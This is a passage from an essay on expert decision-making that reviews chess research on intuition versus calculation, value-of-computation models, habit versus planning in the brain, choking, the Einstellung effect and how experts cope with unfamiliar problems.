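A more direct way to measure what thinking adds is to compare a player's first idea with their final move. In *The Role of Intuition and Deliberative Thinking in Experts' Superior Tactical Decision-Making* (2012), Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues asked players to think aloud about tactical problems, then used a chess program to rate the first move each player mentioned and the move they finally chose. Final choices were better than first moves among both the experts, whose rating averaged 2194, and the weaker tournament players. The benefit appeared on both easy and difficult problems.

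Each of these problems had a clear best move, which favours calculation. In a quiet position with several reasonable moves, there is less to correct by thinking longer. The strongest group was also weaker than the grandmasters in the Monaco tournament, so the study doesn't show whether the best players still benefit from more thinking.

*When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, the four-position experiment described earlier, included players of that strength. After quickly choosing a first move and listing candidates, the players had another four minutes to make a final choice. The average quality of their moves rose from 3.05 to 3.36 out of 5. Nearly all the improvement came in tactical positions, where one inaccurate move can decide the game and players need to calculate. In strategic positions, which call for a long-term plan, the extra time made no reliable difference.

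The masters in the strongest group did no better after four minutes than after 15 seconds, while both weaker groups improved. The masters still had room to improve, since their moves averaged 3.75 out of 5. But this result is weaker support for trained intuition than it looks, because the difference between the groups in how much they gained from extra time was not statistically reliable (p = 0.07). Ten masters choosing moves in four positions give only 40 pairs of decisions, too few to detect an effect as small as the one in Monaco, about two extra blunders in 1,000 moves. It is more likely that masters gain too little for this experiment to detect than that they gain nothing.

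In Raab and colleagues' replication with weaker players, the average rating of the moves rose from 2.32 under time pressure to 2.93 without it. In tactical positions it rose more, from 2.22 to 3.11, and a chess program's ratings of the moves also improved. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones. The significance tests printed beside the averages compare tactical positions with strategic ones, not fast choices with slow ones. An additional analysis of fast and slow choices found no significant effects. Judging by the averages, though, the weaker players seem to have gained about twice as much from thinking as the players in the original experiment did.

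The replication also found that the gap between fast and slow choices was smaller for stronger players. This agrees with the original result, and makes sense if good players' first ideas leave less for calculation to improve. In all these studies the experimenter set the time, which matters because players normally decide for themselves when to think longer. Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* reports that slower moves in professional games are worse on average, but players may be slow because they find the position hard.

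### Measuring depth in a simpler game

Chess is so complicated that researchers have struggled to build a model that predicts an individual's moves. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler game that still rewards look-ahead. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion possible positions before the end, far more than the usual laboratory task.

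Their model of a player starts with a quick evaluation of the board. It computes a weighted sum of useful features, such as three of the player's pieces in a line with space for a fourth. Before each move it leaves out some features at random, to represent lapses of attention, and adds random noise to its estimates.

To look ahead, the model estimates the value of each candidate move, discards those that seem much worse than the best, and examines the opponent's replies to the most promising one. It assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player, and updates the value of the original move to match. In an example from the paper, a move's value fell from 2.3 to 0.3 after the model examined the replies. The model then continues with whichever line now looks best. Planning depth is the length of the best line it has found when it stops.

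In games between people, the model predicted 40.8% of moves it had not seen before. Van Opheusden and colleagues compared it with 22 alternatives and found that models without look-ahead, or without lapses of attention, predicted people's moves less well. They had fitted the model only to people's choices, but its search also partly predicted how long players would take and which squares they would look at. These predictions are stronger evidence of planning than a fit to choices alone.

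In an experiment on what changes with practice, 30 people played against computer opponents over five sessions. They gained 90 Elo points on average. According to the model, deeper planning added 36 points and fewer lapses of attention added 46, while slightly worse feature weights lowered their ratings by 6.6. These effects add up to about 75 points, leaving about 15 unexplained. Planning depth rose by about a quarter of a step per session. The players also moved faster in later sessions, so longer thinking time doesn't explain the deeper planning.

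The largest share of the improvement therefore came from noticing what was on the board, which is closer to recognition than to planning. The two gains may also have a common cause. In a separate memory test, better players more accurately rebuilt the features the model uses to evaluate positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that seeing these features more clearly lets players evaluate each position faster, and so look at more positions in the same time.

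Another experiment shows that deeper search doesn't always lead to better play. Thirty people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time they planned further ahead, as the model predicted, but they played no better. According to the model, players overlooked more features under the longest limit, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra depth. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the same model that produced the depth estimates, and the experiment didn't separately test why attention got worse.

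Fitted depths were mostly between 4 and 6, higher than players reported and earlier studies had found. Van Opheusden and colleagues caution against reading these as the number of moves a person plans in detail. Errors build up along each line, so the later steps are only loosely planned. The model also often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing, whereas people tend to stop. A version that stopped earlier gave lower depths, but depth still increased with skill.

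The 1,000 people who had each played at least 100 games on a phone app also planned more deeply and lapsed less often as they gained experience. Their evaluations improved too, unlike those of the laboratory players, probably because they started out worse.

None of these players had anything like a grandmaster's experience. Gobet and Waters (2023) note in *Searching for answers* that the game is relatively simple and that beginners can see most of what matters in it. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect expertise in chess or Go to depend partly on features that people discover only through long experience or teaching. The relative contributions of planning and attention may therefore be very different in the first few hours of a new game than after ten years of chess.

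### How recognition guides the search

Gobet's *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* describes SEARCH, a computer model that shows how recognition and look-ahead can depend on each other. In each position, the model tries to recognize chunks and templates, which suggest a move. It simulates the move, updates its internal picture of the board, and tries to recognize patterns in the new position. The line of moves ends when the model can evaluate the position or when its picture of the board is too unclear to continue. The model then starts another line.

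In a version of the simulation with 150,000 chunks, which Gobet treats as roughly grandmaster level, 62% of the moves came from templates, 23% from smaller chunks, and 15% from heuristics, rules of thumb that don't depend on recognizing a particular pattern. So even when the simulated grandmaster looked several plies ahead, about 85% of the moves it considered came from recognition. These figures come from the simulation because nobody can directly measure where a real grandmaster's candidate moves come from.

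Templates can also let a player skip steps. A template for a position that often arises from a certain opening may be linked to a template for the endgame that tends to follow. The player can then think about getting from one to the other without working out each move in between. A transcript might show only a short line of moves even if the player's plan extended much further.

The model may also explain why some very strong players search less than those just below them. In an experiment by Pertti Saariluoma with tactical positions and a ten-minute limit, masters rated around 2200 considered an average of 52 positions, while an international master and a grandmaster considered only 23. Gobet suggests that players learn which moves go with which patterns before they learn to evaluate those patterns, so they search more at first and less later. Saariluoma's result is weak evidence for this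 because it includes only two players at the top level. Campitelli and Gobet found much larger searches, which show that strong masters still calculate a great deal when they can't evaluate a position at sight.

Players who rely on recognition to choose which lines to search can also miss better ones. Saariluoma gave masters positions with two ways to force checkmate, one familiar and the other shorter but unusual. They usually chose the familiar one. Looking further along that line would only have confirmed that it worked. To find the shorter mate, they would have had to consider an unfamiliar first move.

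## When extra thinking pays and when it does harm

The masters who chose the familiar checkmate in Saariluoma's experiment lost nothing by missing the shorter one, since either would have won the game. Searching longer would only have used up their time. In other positions, an extra minute of thought can decide the result. Whether to keep thinking depends on how likely more thought is to improve the choice, and on what else the time could be used for.

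### The value of computation

In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave this trade-off an exact form. They defined the value of computation as the expected improvement in a decision from more thinking, minus the cost of the thinking. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea back to 1968, when I. J. Good proposed using it to control search in chess. For a single piece of thinking, the formula is:

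value of computation = expected value of the best option after thinking − value of the present favourite − cost of thinking.

Suppose a chess player is choosing between two moves. Move A gives a 0.60 chance of winning. Move B is a sacrifice that the player hasn't worked out, and its chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.35 or 0.75. B's average is 0.55, so a player who has to move at once should choose A. A player who works B out first will play it if its chance is 0.75 and otherwise play A. The average chance of winning is then (0.60 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.675, which is 0.075 higher than if the player chose A at once. Working B out is therefore worthwhile if doing so lowers the player's chance of winning by less than 0.075, for example by leaving less time for later moves.

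| Possible values of B | Average value of B | Expected result after working B out | Gain over choosing A at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 or 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.675 | 0.075 |
| 0.15 or 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.775 | 0.175 |
| 0.52 or 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0 |

The gain is larger when B could be very good or very bad, because the player can choose B if it is good and A if it is bad. If B is worth either 0.52 or 0.58, the player will choose A in both cases, so finding out B's value doesn't help.

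A thinker should stop when no further computation has positive value. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that the full definition of this value includes the benefit of any later thinking that the computation leads to. Suppose a player can choose between a move with a 0.60 chance of winning and a sacrifice with a 0.80 chance if two separate defences both fail, and 0.30 otherwise. Each defence has an even chance of failing. Checking only one can't change the choice, because even if that defence fails, the sacrifice has only a 0.55 chance of winning on average. Checking both gives a one-in-four chance of finding that the sacrifice is worth 0.80, which raises the player's expected chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.65. A player who considered only the benefit of the next check would never start. Hay and colleagues call this rule myopic and prove that someone who follows it never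 thinks for too long but often stops too early.

They also prove that the best policy uses, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the first example, this limit is 7.5 if each computation costs 0.01. In an unlucky case, though, it can be right to spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. If the evidence for and against B keeps cancelling out, the player is back at the start, and the time already spent is no reason to stop.

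Nobody can do this calculation before every thought, because it takes time too. People could still come close to the right amount of thinking if they learned from experience in which kinds of situation thinking helps.

### How brains choose between habit and planning

Neuroscientists have used similar reasoning to explain when people and animals act from habit. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) that the brain runs a habit system and a planning system side by side and relies on whichever gives the more certain estimate.

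In their theory, planning becomes less accurate with each step ahead because an animal has to skip some branches of the decision tree. Stored values require no search, but learning from a reward spreads back from the last action to the first only gradually, over many trials. Planning is therefore more accurate early in training. Stored values improve with practice and become more reliable than planning for actions some steps away from the reward.

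This fits the results of the tests described in the first section, in which researchers make a reward unattractive. Like people, rats trained for a long time to press a lever for food keep pressing it even when they no longer want the food. But even well-trained rats still respond to the change if they have two actions that lead to different foods. According to the theory, this is because they have less experience of each action.

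Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, added the reward lost while planning. In their model, planning gives accurate values but is slow. The habit system stores a range of likely values for each action, and the brain uses these ranges to estimate how much it would gain by knowing the true value. This expected gain is the same kind of quantity as the 0.075 in the chess example. The reward lost is the average reward per second multiplied by the number of seconds planning takes. If an animal normally earns a pellet every ten seconds, it loses a fifth of a pellet by pausing for two seconds. Planning is worthwhile only if the expected gain is larger than this loss.

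In a simulated version of the lever task, the model stopped planning after about 100 trials, when the ranges for the two available actions hardly overlapped any more. Simulated animals that had trained for 40 trials changed their behaviour as soon as the food lost its value, while those that had trained for 240 carried on as before at first. The model also fits an old observation that rats often pause at a junction in a maze and look one way and then the other, and do this less as they get to know the maze.

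Keramati and colleagues expect the animal to keep planning even after long training when two options are about equally good, because the ranges still overlap. In Daw and colleagues' theory, the value of one option doesn't affect whether the animal plans about another. Both accounts can explain the behavior of the well-trained rats with two foods, so that experiment doesn't decide between them.

Both theories have a weakness that matters for experts. They rely on the habit system's estimate of its own uncertainty, which is based on past experience. If the world changes without warning, that estimate stays low, so the animal has no reason to plan just when planning would help most. The commuter from the first section has the same problem on the morning the bridge closes. Keramati and colleagues also assume for simplicity that planning gives perfect information, which they acknowledge isn't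 true of every task.

People don't always plan more as a problem gets harder. In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, participants planned more as the task became more complex, but fell back on habit when they were also very uncertain about where their actions would lead. This is reasonable, since a plan is only as good as the internal model behind it.

Human habits are also surprisingly easy to override. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned to press a different key for each of four symbols. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials. The researchers then swapped two of the keys. When people had to respond very fast, the well-practised group pressed the old keys more often than the other group.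 When people had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ, so that was enough time to override four days of practice. However, overriding the habit only required remembering a new rule, and the task involved no look-ahead. Dolan and Dayan think much more work is needed on how the brain chooses between the two systems.

### Thinking time in online chess

If people are sensitive to the value of computation, chess players should think longest in positions where looking deeper would improve their move. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, using 12.49 million games from the website Lichess. They used the chess program Stockfish to find the moves it would choose after a very shallow search (depth 1) and a deep one (depth 15). They defined the benefit of computation as the difference in the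 estimated chance of winning between the two moves.

In all 11 time formats, players thought longer when the benefit of thinking longer was greater. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds, the same share of the total time.

A player can't know what a search will find before doing it, so Russek and colleagues also calculated the benefit a player could expect, given how uncertain the first evaluations were. This expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Players thought longer in uncertain positions even when their analysis could only confirm the program's first choice. The extra thinking was still reasonable, just as it is reasonable to work out B in the example even though half the time the answer will be to play A.

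The relationship was closer in stronger players, though Russek and colleagues describe the increase as modest. It was weak at every skill level, with typical correlations within a game of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, so most of the variation in thinking time must have other causes. Players also adjusted less to the time left on their clocks than they should have. Russek and colleagues estimated how quickly players' chances of winning fell as the clock ran down. By that estimate, players should have sped up steadily, but they were slowest when they had a moderate amount of time left.

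Stockfish's shallow search may be a poor stand-in for a weak player's first idea, but the results were similar when Russek and colleagues replaced it with a program trained to imitate lower-rated players. Another possibility, which is harder to rule out, is that players slow down when a position looks confusing, without any sense of what they will gain. Russek and colleagues don't claim to know how players decide when to slow down. If confusing positions tend to be those where deeper search changes the best move, slowing down when confused is a good rule.

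Thinking longer in the right positions helps only if the player then finds better moves. In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues examined two positions that had each come up more than 12,000 times on Lichess. Deeper search raised the chance of winning by about 0.15 in one position and didn't change the best move in the other. Players in slower games chose better moves than players in faster games only in the position where deeper search helped. The improvement eventually levelled off, and weaker players gained the most. The study covered only two positions, and players chose their own time format, so those in slower games may have differed in other ways. But the results agree with the experiments in which researchers set the time limit.

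### Why fast professional moves are often better

Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, seem to have found the opposite. They analyzed 80,359 moves from 1,592 games between professionals rated at least 2500 Elo, leaving out each player's first 15 moves, which professionals often know by heart. Players chose Stockfish's preferred move 56.5% of the time, and were 2.3 percentage points less likely to choose it for each extra minute they thought.

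This doesn't conflict with the Lichess results if players stop early when the choice is easy. Suppose a player finds the best move in 90% of easy positions after one minute. In hard positions, the player finds it 30% of the time after one minute and 45% of the time after six. A sensible player will spend one minute on the easy positions and six on the hard ones. The fast moves will then be right 90% of the time and the slow moves only 45%, even though the extra time improved the player's accuracy in the hard positions.

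Sunde and colleagues give a similar explanation, using a model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until one option seems clearly better. Strong evidence ends the process early and usually points to the right answer, so long deliberation is a sign that the evidence was weak.

They also tried to account for difficulty. When they adjusted for the player's remaining time, the complexity of the position, and the gap in value between the best and second-best moves, the drop per minute shrank from 2.3 points to 1.6. However, they measured complexity by how many positions Stockfish had to examine, and a position that is simple for a program can still baffle a grandmaster. The remaining 1.6 points may therefore still reflect hard positions, so they don't show that players would have done better by moving sooner.

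When the analysis counted only whether a player chose the best move, the drop was steeper in complex positions, and Sunde and colleagues suggest that thinking longer doesn't help players find the best move there. The pattern reversed when they measured how much worse the chosen move was than the best one. So there is little reason in these data to trust intuition more as positions become more complex.

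Some of the long thinks may still have been wasteful. Professionals spent more time when the best two moves were close in value, which is when choosing the worse one does the least harm. They had to analyse the moves to learn that they were close, but once a player has found no real difference, comparing them further has little benefit.

### When thinking makes things worse

In the example with moves A and B, thinking could waste time but couldn't lead to a worse choice on average, because the player learned B's true value. In practice, analysis can be wrong. Suppose it correctly shows whether B is good or bad only 60% of the time, and the player always believes it. The expected result is then 0.595, slightly below the 0.60 from choosing A without thinking. With these numbers, analysis does harm if it is right less than 62.5% of the time. The harm comes from trusting the analysis too much,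 since a player who knew how unreliable it was would ignore it.

Thinking can also interfere with carrying out an action. The psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr studied choking, in which skilled people perform worse than usual under pressure. In an experiment described in Scientific American, they trained 54 novice golfers to putt. One group practised normally, another practised while doing a distracting task, and a third practised in front of a video camera after hearing that a golf professional would review the recording. In a later test under pressure, the first two groups got worse, but the third did not. Beilock and Carr concluded that pressure makes people pay attention to movements they normally make without thinking, and that the third group had got used to paying attention to their movements.

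They also found that experienced golfers remembered less about individual putts than novices did, which suggests that experts pay less attention to each step. Beilock and other colleagues later had soccer players dribble a ball through a row of cones. Experienced players were slower when they had to keep track of which part of the foot touched the ball than when they had to listen for a particular word. Novices did better when they paid attention to their feet.

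Just describing a skill can make people perform it worse. In 2008 Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson had golfers learn a putting task, then spend a few minutes either describing their movements in detail or doing an unrelated verbal task. Among the more skilled golfers, those who had described their movements then found it harder to putt at their earlier standard than those who had done the unrelated task. Describing the movements didn't have this effect on less skilled golfers. The more skilled group was only of intermediate ability, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to professionals.

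Pressure affects mental work differently. DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) compare two explanations for choking, that people monitor themselves too closely and that worry distracts them from the task. In mental arithmetic, the evidence favours distraction, because pressure mainly harms performance on hard, unpractised problems that fill short-term memory. Looking ahead in chess also puts a heavy load on memory, so a player under pressure is more likely to suffer from distraction than from too much self-monitoring.

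The philosopher Barbara Montero doubts that the sports experiments reveal much about how experts normally think. In *Choking Under Pressure*, she argues that researchers may be asking experts to concentrate on things they usually ignore, such as the moment when a golf swing reaches its highest point. Experts may then do worse because this kind of attention is unfamiliar. Psychologists also disagree about how much advanced golfers think about what they are doing when left to themselves. *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, by Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson, contrasts the view that they think less with accounts in which they think more.

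Even if Beilock and Carr are right, their results provide little evidence about planning, because monitoring the angle of a wrist is different from working out where different shots would lead. Golfers choose a club and judge the slope of a green before the swing, when there is no movement to disrupt. Chess has no skilled movement to disrupt, since anyone can move a piece.

### Giving reasons and not thinking at all

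Thinking about why you like or dislike something can distort judgments of taste. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. Students who just rated the jams agreed fairly well with the tasters, with an average correlation of 0.55. The correlation was only 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people concentrate on reasons that are easy to put into words, and then change their opinions to match.

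The students in the jam experiment were not experts, and agreement with trained tasters is a questionable standard for what someone ought to enjoy. Listing reasons is also a form of deliberation that doesn't involve looking ahead. A physician or investor who has to explain a choice might also give too much weight to whatever is easiest to say, but the experiment doesn't test this.

In 2006 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues claimed that people make complex choices better when they don't consciously think about them. Participants read about four cars, each with either four or twelve features. Some then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others solved word puzzles. When the cars had twelve features, the people who had solved puzzles chose the best car more often. Dijksterhuis and colleagues called this "deliberation without attention" and argued that these participants had kept weighing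 the features unconsciously.

Later attempts to repeat the result often failed. In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues ran a large replication with 399 participants, under conditions that were supposed to favour the effect, and found no advantage for the distracted group. They also combined the earlier studies and found that the positive results came from small samples, which are more likely to produce large differences by chance. There is now no good reason to expect people to decide better after doing puzzles than after thinking about the options. The failed replications don't count against trained intuition, because the participants had no experience to draw on and had only just read the information about the cars.

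### Do experts deliberate?

Hubert Dreyfus went further than most psychologists in separating expertise from deliberation. With his brother Stuart, he described five stages of skill, from novice to expert. Novices follow rules and competent performers choose a plan, but experts normally see what to do and do it, without solving a problem or making a decision. Dreyfus accepted that chess masters also analyse positions, but he thought their analysis starts from an intuitive grasp of them that isn't based on reasons.

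As evidence, the brothers described a demonstration in which Julio Kaplan, an international master, played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard about once a second. He more than held his own, and the brothers concluded that he could play well without analysis. But they tested only one player, and adding numbers left his visual imagination largely free for looking ahead. Five seconds may also be long enough for several steps, as the first section explained.

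Montero and the chess player Cory Evans replied that chess intuition is rational throughout. They argue that even a player who moves at once can justify the move with chess concepts and principles. Evans, who was strong at very fast chess, thought that a player with half a second left might still deliberate extremely quickly. They also note that players in world championship matches choose mostly orthodox openings, while unsound openings are common in lightning games. An unsound opening is more likely to succeed when the opponent has no time to work out what is wrong with it, which suggests that thinking time matters even to very strong players.

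Their argument has a gap, however, because a player who gives a good reason for a move may have thought of it only after choosing the move. Gobet considers both views too extreme. In *Concepts without intuition lose the game* (2011), he argues that chess experts combine intuition with deliberate search, and that both depend on how they perceive the position. He adds that Dreyfus and his critics neglect emotions, which he considers important for acquiring and keeping expertise.

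In 2016, Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain proposed another alternative, arguing that practice makes the details of an action automatic and so frees attention for larger decisions. For example, an experienced mountain biker doesn't have to think about balancing, but may think hard about which line to take down a steep slope. On this view, experts think little in easy conditions and more as conditions get harder. This could also explain why skilled golfers perform worse when they attend to their movements, since that is the part of the task that needs their attention least.

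The chess records fit this account better than they fit the strongest version of Dreyfus's. Stronger players on Lichess were more likely than weaker ones to slow down where deeper search would help. Most of these players were far below grandmaster strength, so Dreyfus could have replied that they were not yet experts in his sense. That reply is harder to make about the professionals whom Sunde and colleagues studied. They spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each move after the opening, and one of them thought about a single move for more than an hour.

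## Unfamiliar problems and misleading familiarity

Slowing down when a position looks confusing is a good rule only if hard problems look confusing. An expert who meets a problem that fits no stored pattern, as the crews at the pumping station did, will usually notice. But sometimes a familiar pattern fits well enough that the expert sees little reason to keep thinking and misses a better answer.

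### The Einstellung effect

In 1942 Abraham Luchins gave people puzzles about measuring water with three jugs. To get 100 units from jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3, you fill the largest jug, then use it to fill the 21-unit jug once and the 3-unit jug twice. The same method solved five puzzles in a row. A later puzzle asked for 20 units from jugs of 23, 49 and 3. The method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *Inflexibility of Experts* that over 80% of participants missed the shorter method on puzzles like this. When only the shorter method would work, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who hadn't practised the longer one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, in which an idea that comes to mind at once in a familiar setting keeps people from finding a better one.

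Luchins's participants had practised on only a few puzzles. To see whether experts are also vulnerable, Bilalić and colleagues showed strong chess players a position in which White could force checkmate in two ways. One was the smothered mate, which young players learn early. White sacrifices the queen so that a black piece blocks the king's last escape square, and a knight gives checkmate on the fifth move. The other starts with the same queen check but continues with a less familiar queen move, and gives checkmate on the third move. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win, and thought aloud as they searched.

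All the players saw the smothered mate first, then looked for something shorter. Every grandmaster found the three-move mate, but only half of the international masters, 18% of the masters and none of the candidate masters did. The researchers then moved one black bishop to guard a square the knight needed, so the smothered mate no longer worked. Everyone who had missed the three-move mate now found it.

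To measure the effect, Bilalić and colleagues gave the changed position to weaker players who had not seen the original.

| Stronger players, familiar mate available | Found the shorter mate | Weaker players, familiar mate removed | Found the shorter mate |
|---|---|---|---|
| International masters | 50% | Class A | 63% |
| Masters | 18% | Class B | 13% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | Class C (average players) | 0% |

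Each group on the left did about as well as players rated 600 Elo points (three standard deviations) lower. A gap that large normally gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.97. The estimate is rough because there were only 24 weaker players and the last row compares two groups in which nobody succeeded. But a second experiment, with four ordinary tactical positions, gave a similar result. Masters found the best move 69% of the time when a familiar alternative was available, and class B players found it 66% of the time when it wasn't.

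Twelve other experts did not expect this. After seeing both solutions to the first problem, they guessed that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

After seeing the smothered mate, the players who failed typically kept searching for eight or nine seconds, about as long as the seven to ten seconds the successful players needed. That is still a short search for players with unlimited time. The experiment shows that a familiar solution makes a better one harder to find quickly, but not whether the candidate masters would have found the better one if they had been made to look for five minutes.

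### How a first idea biases the search

In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) describe a further experiment that recorded where candidate masters looked while working on the same two positions. Those who saw the original position said they were searching for a shorter mate, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate. They spent little time on the squares needed for the shorter mate, and none of them found it. Those who saw the changed position divided their attention evenly at first, then concentrated on the important squares shortly before announcing the solution. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that a recognized pattern directs attention to whatever fits it, without the player noticing.

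Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts, with an average rating of 2223, and 17 unrated club players. Each position seemed to offer a familiar checkmate in one corner, though the mate didn't work. In one position, the familiar move was still good, but a better move was available elsewhere. Eight of the 17 players in each group chose the familiar move. They kept looking at the corner, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked away.

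In the other three positions, the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the club players avoided it. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that finding a flaw in the familiar move gave the players a reason to search elsewhere. The study included only one position where the familiar move was good, so the equal numbers in the two groups don't show that skill makes no difference. Sheridan and Reingold also warn that looking time is an imperfect measure, since a player may return to a corner to work out how a move elsewhere would affect the pieces there.

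These results expose a weakness in checking an idea by mental simulation, as Klein's fire commanders did. Simulation will usually reveal a blunder, but it gives the player no reason to reject the smothered mate, which does win. To discover that it is second best, the player has to find a better move, and the first idea biases that search too. A physician whose patient nearly fits a common disease may have the same problem. Extra thinking helps less than it seems to if most of it goes into re-examining the first idea.

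It might help to imagine that the first option is unavailable and then look again, which is roughly what moving the bishop forced players to do. The experiments did not test this advice, and it may not remove the bias completely. Experts who had already seen the original position took 78 seconds to solve the changed one, while a similar group who had not seen the original took 37 seconds.

### Why stronger players are less affected

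In all of Bilalić and colleagues' experiments, the Einstellung effect was weaker in more skilled players. In the tactical positions, the strongest players often saw the best move immediately, so they had no inferior idea to overcome. When they missed it at first, they were also more likely than weaker players to find it later. In three of the positions, international masters and grandmasters did so in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 13 of 24 for masters and 11 of 32 for candidate masters.

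A third experiment used a long-term plan instead of a tactical trick. Twelve specialists in one opening saw a position where a standard plan works, then one where a small change makes the plan bad. The third position kept that change but added others that made the plan good again. Only four players, all grandmasters, chose the plan. Most of the others thought of it but rejected it. These four were dissatisfied with their other options, so they went back and worked out what the plan would lead to. The players' knowledge had led them to expect the plan to fail, and looking further ahead corrected that mistake.

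In another experiment, however, people who knew more about baseball did worse on some word puzzles. Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, asked people to find one word that goes with three others, such as "glass" for "plate", "broken" and "shot". The puzzles they did worse on suggested a wrong answer to anyone who knew baseball, such as "home" to go with "plate".

The two findings are compatible. A grandmaster knows the smothered mate better than a candidate master does, but also knows the rarer mate better and can recall it within a few seconds. Extra knowledge of baseball made the wrong answer more tempting without making the right one easier to find. We should therefore expect expertise to protect people from a misleading familiar answer only when they also know the better answer or are skilled enough at analysis to work it out.

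Bilalić and colleagues propose that the same mechanism causes many other biases, including the tendency of political experts and scientists to discount evidence against their theories. This may be true, but chess players' eye movements are only indirect evidence for it.

### Outside the expert's specialty

Chess players usually specialize in a few openings, so researchers can test experts on positions where they have fewer patterns to rely on. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), Bilalić and colleagues asked players who were equally strong overall but specialized in different openings to remember positions and choose moves, both within and outside their own openings. *No level up!* (Gobet, Johnston and colleagues, 2014) reports that all but one of the players did best on positions from their own openings. On average, they performed one standard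 deviation worse on positions from other openings.

Outside their specialty, chess players perform about 200 Elo points worse, enough to lower a player's expected score against an equal opponent from 0.5 to 0.24. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) says that a grandmaster outside her specialty would play like a master. This extrapolates from tests of memory and problem solving to whole games, where players can often steer towards positions they know. Even at master level, she would still be very strong, because most of her skill carries over.

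The players also looked further ahead and considered fewer alternatives within their own openings than outside them, perhaps because outside them they no longer knew which moves deserved attention. Recognition guides the search, so planning can't simply take over when intuition fails.

Some knowledge of chess openings is pure memory. Chassy and Gobet analyzed 76,562 games to find where players left the known sequences, and estimated that masters know about 100,000 opening moves. They call this knowledge compiled search because it stores the results of decades of analysis, so players can use them without repeating the work. It is a kind of amortisation in which other people have done most of the planning.

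These memorized moves apply only to the usual starting position. In Chess960, a variant promoted by the former world champion Bobby Fischer, the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements, drawn at random, so players have to think from the first move. A good test of how they handle novelty would have the same people play both forms of the game with the same time limits and compare their move quality and thinking time. Chess960 is only partly new, though. The pawns start in their usual places, the pieces move as they always do, and familiar attacks and pawn structures soon appear, so players can still use many of the chunks that guide recognition and search.

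### When the rules change

In 1989, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg introduced a more disruptive kind of novelty by changing the rules of bridge. Experts and novices played the modified games against a computer. According to Bilalić and colleagues, changes to how the game looked gave novices more trouble, whereas deep changes to its structure gave experts more trouble. Wiley gives a new bidding procedure as an example. The usual explanation is that the experts' automatic responses suited only the old rules.

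The experts still played the modified game better than the novices. Their performance fell further, but it started from a higher level, and much of what they knew about cards still applied. Bilalić and colleagues also object that a game with new rules is a different game, so bridge players are not yet experts in it. The objection is fair if the study is used as evidence that experts are inflexible within their own field. But rules sometimes change mid-career, and experts then have to cope whether or not we call it the same field.

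Accountants face this problem whenever tax law changes. In a study that Wiley describes, experienced accountants and novices read about a law that disallowed some standard business deductions, and the experienced accountants were less likely to apply it correctly. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, a review of why experts resist change, adds that the novices learned the new rules quickly and improved. Unlike the bridge players, who only lost more of their advantage, the experienced accountants did worse than novices.

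In both cases, the experts had been told about the change. But a bridge player or accountant may know a new rule and still fail to apply it, because the case looks ordinary and the old response comes to mind first.

### Routine and adaptive expertise

In the 1980s the Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki proposed that there are two kinds of expert. Routine experts carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately, but have trouble when conditions change. Adaptive experts also understand why their procedures work, so they can modify them or invent new ones. For example, if the baking powder runs out, a baker who knows that it makes gas can look for something else that does, while one who has only memorized the recipe won't know what to look for.

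Hatano had studied abacus masters, who can calculate quickly by imagining the beads. They could remember unusually long strings of digits but were no better than other people at remembering letters. Hatano and Inagaki thought that people were more likely to become adaptive experts if their work was varied, if they could make mistakes while experimenting without serious consequences, and if those around them valued understanding as well as speed. An abacus operator whose customers want only quick, correct sums has little reason to ask why the method works.

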